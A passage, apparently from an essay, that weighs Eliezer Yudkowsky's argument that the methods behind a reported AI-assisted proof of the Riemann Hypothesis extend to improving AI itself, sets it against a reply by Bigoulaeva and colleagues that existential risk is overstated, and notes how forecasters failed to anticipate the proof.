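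Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, draws the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. The general claim is plausible, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It is less certain that this extends to making better AI. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but judging a new way of training a large model may take weeks and a lot of computation. A proof is also easier to check than most actions in the physical world. Still, the argument for a pretraining limit doesn't show that AI research is beyond a language model's ability, since the web contains a great deal of AI research.

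Bigoulaeva and colleagues can reasonably reply that "overstated" does not mean there is no danger. They call extrapolation from web data "undeniably powerful" and say that its consequences need careful evaluation. They could also say that their conclusion was about existential threats, not ordinary misuse such as breaking into computers. They could argue, too, that abilities which depend on data are easier to predict than abilities which appear from nowhere, so developers would have time to test for them.

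The last reply would matter most for safety if it were true, but recent forecasts are not encouraging. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in about 2035, though some of those predictions may have been out of date. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude itself gave 0.05%. The proof relies on published mathematics that was available to everyone, yet hardly anyone foresaw that an AI system could soon use it to build the proof.
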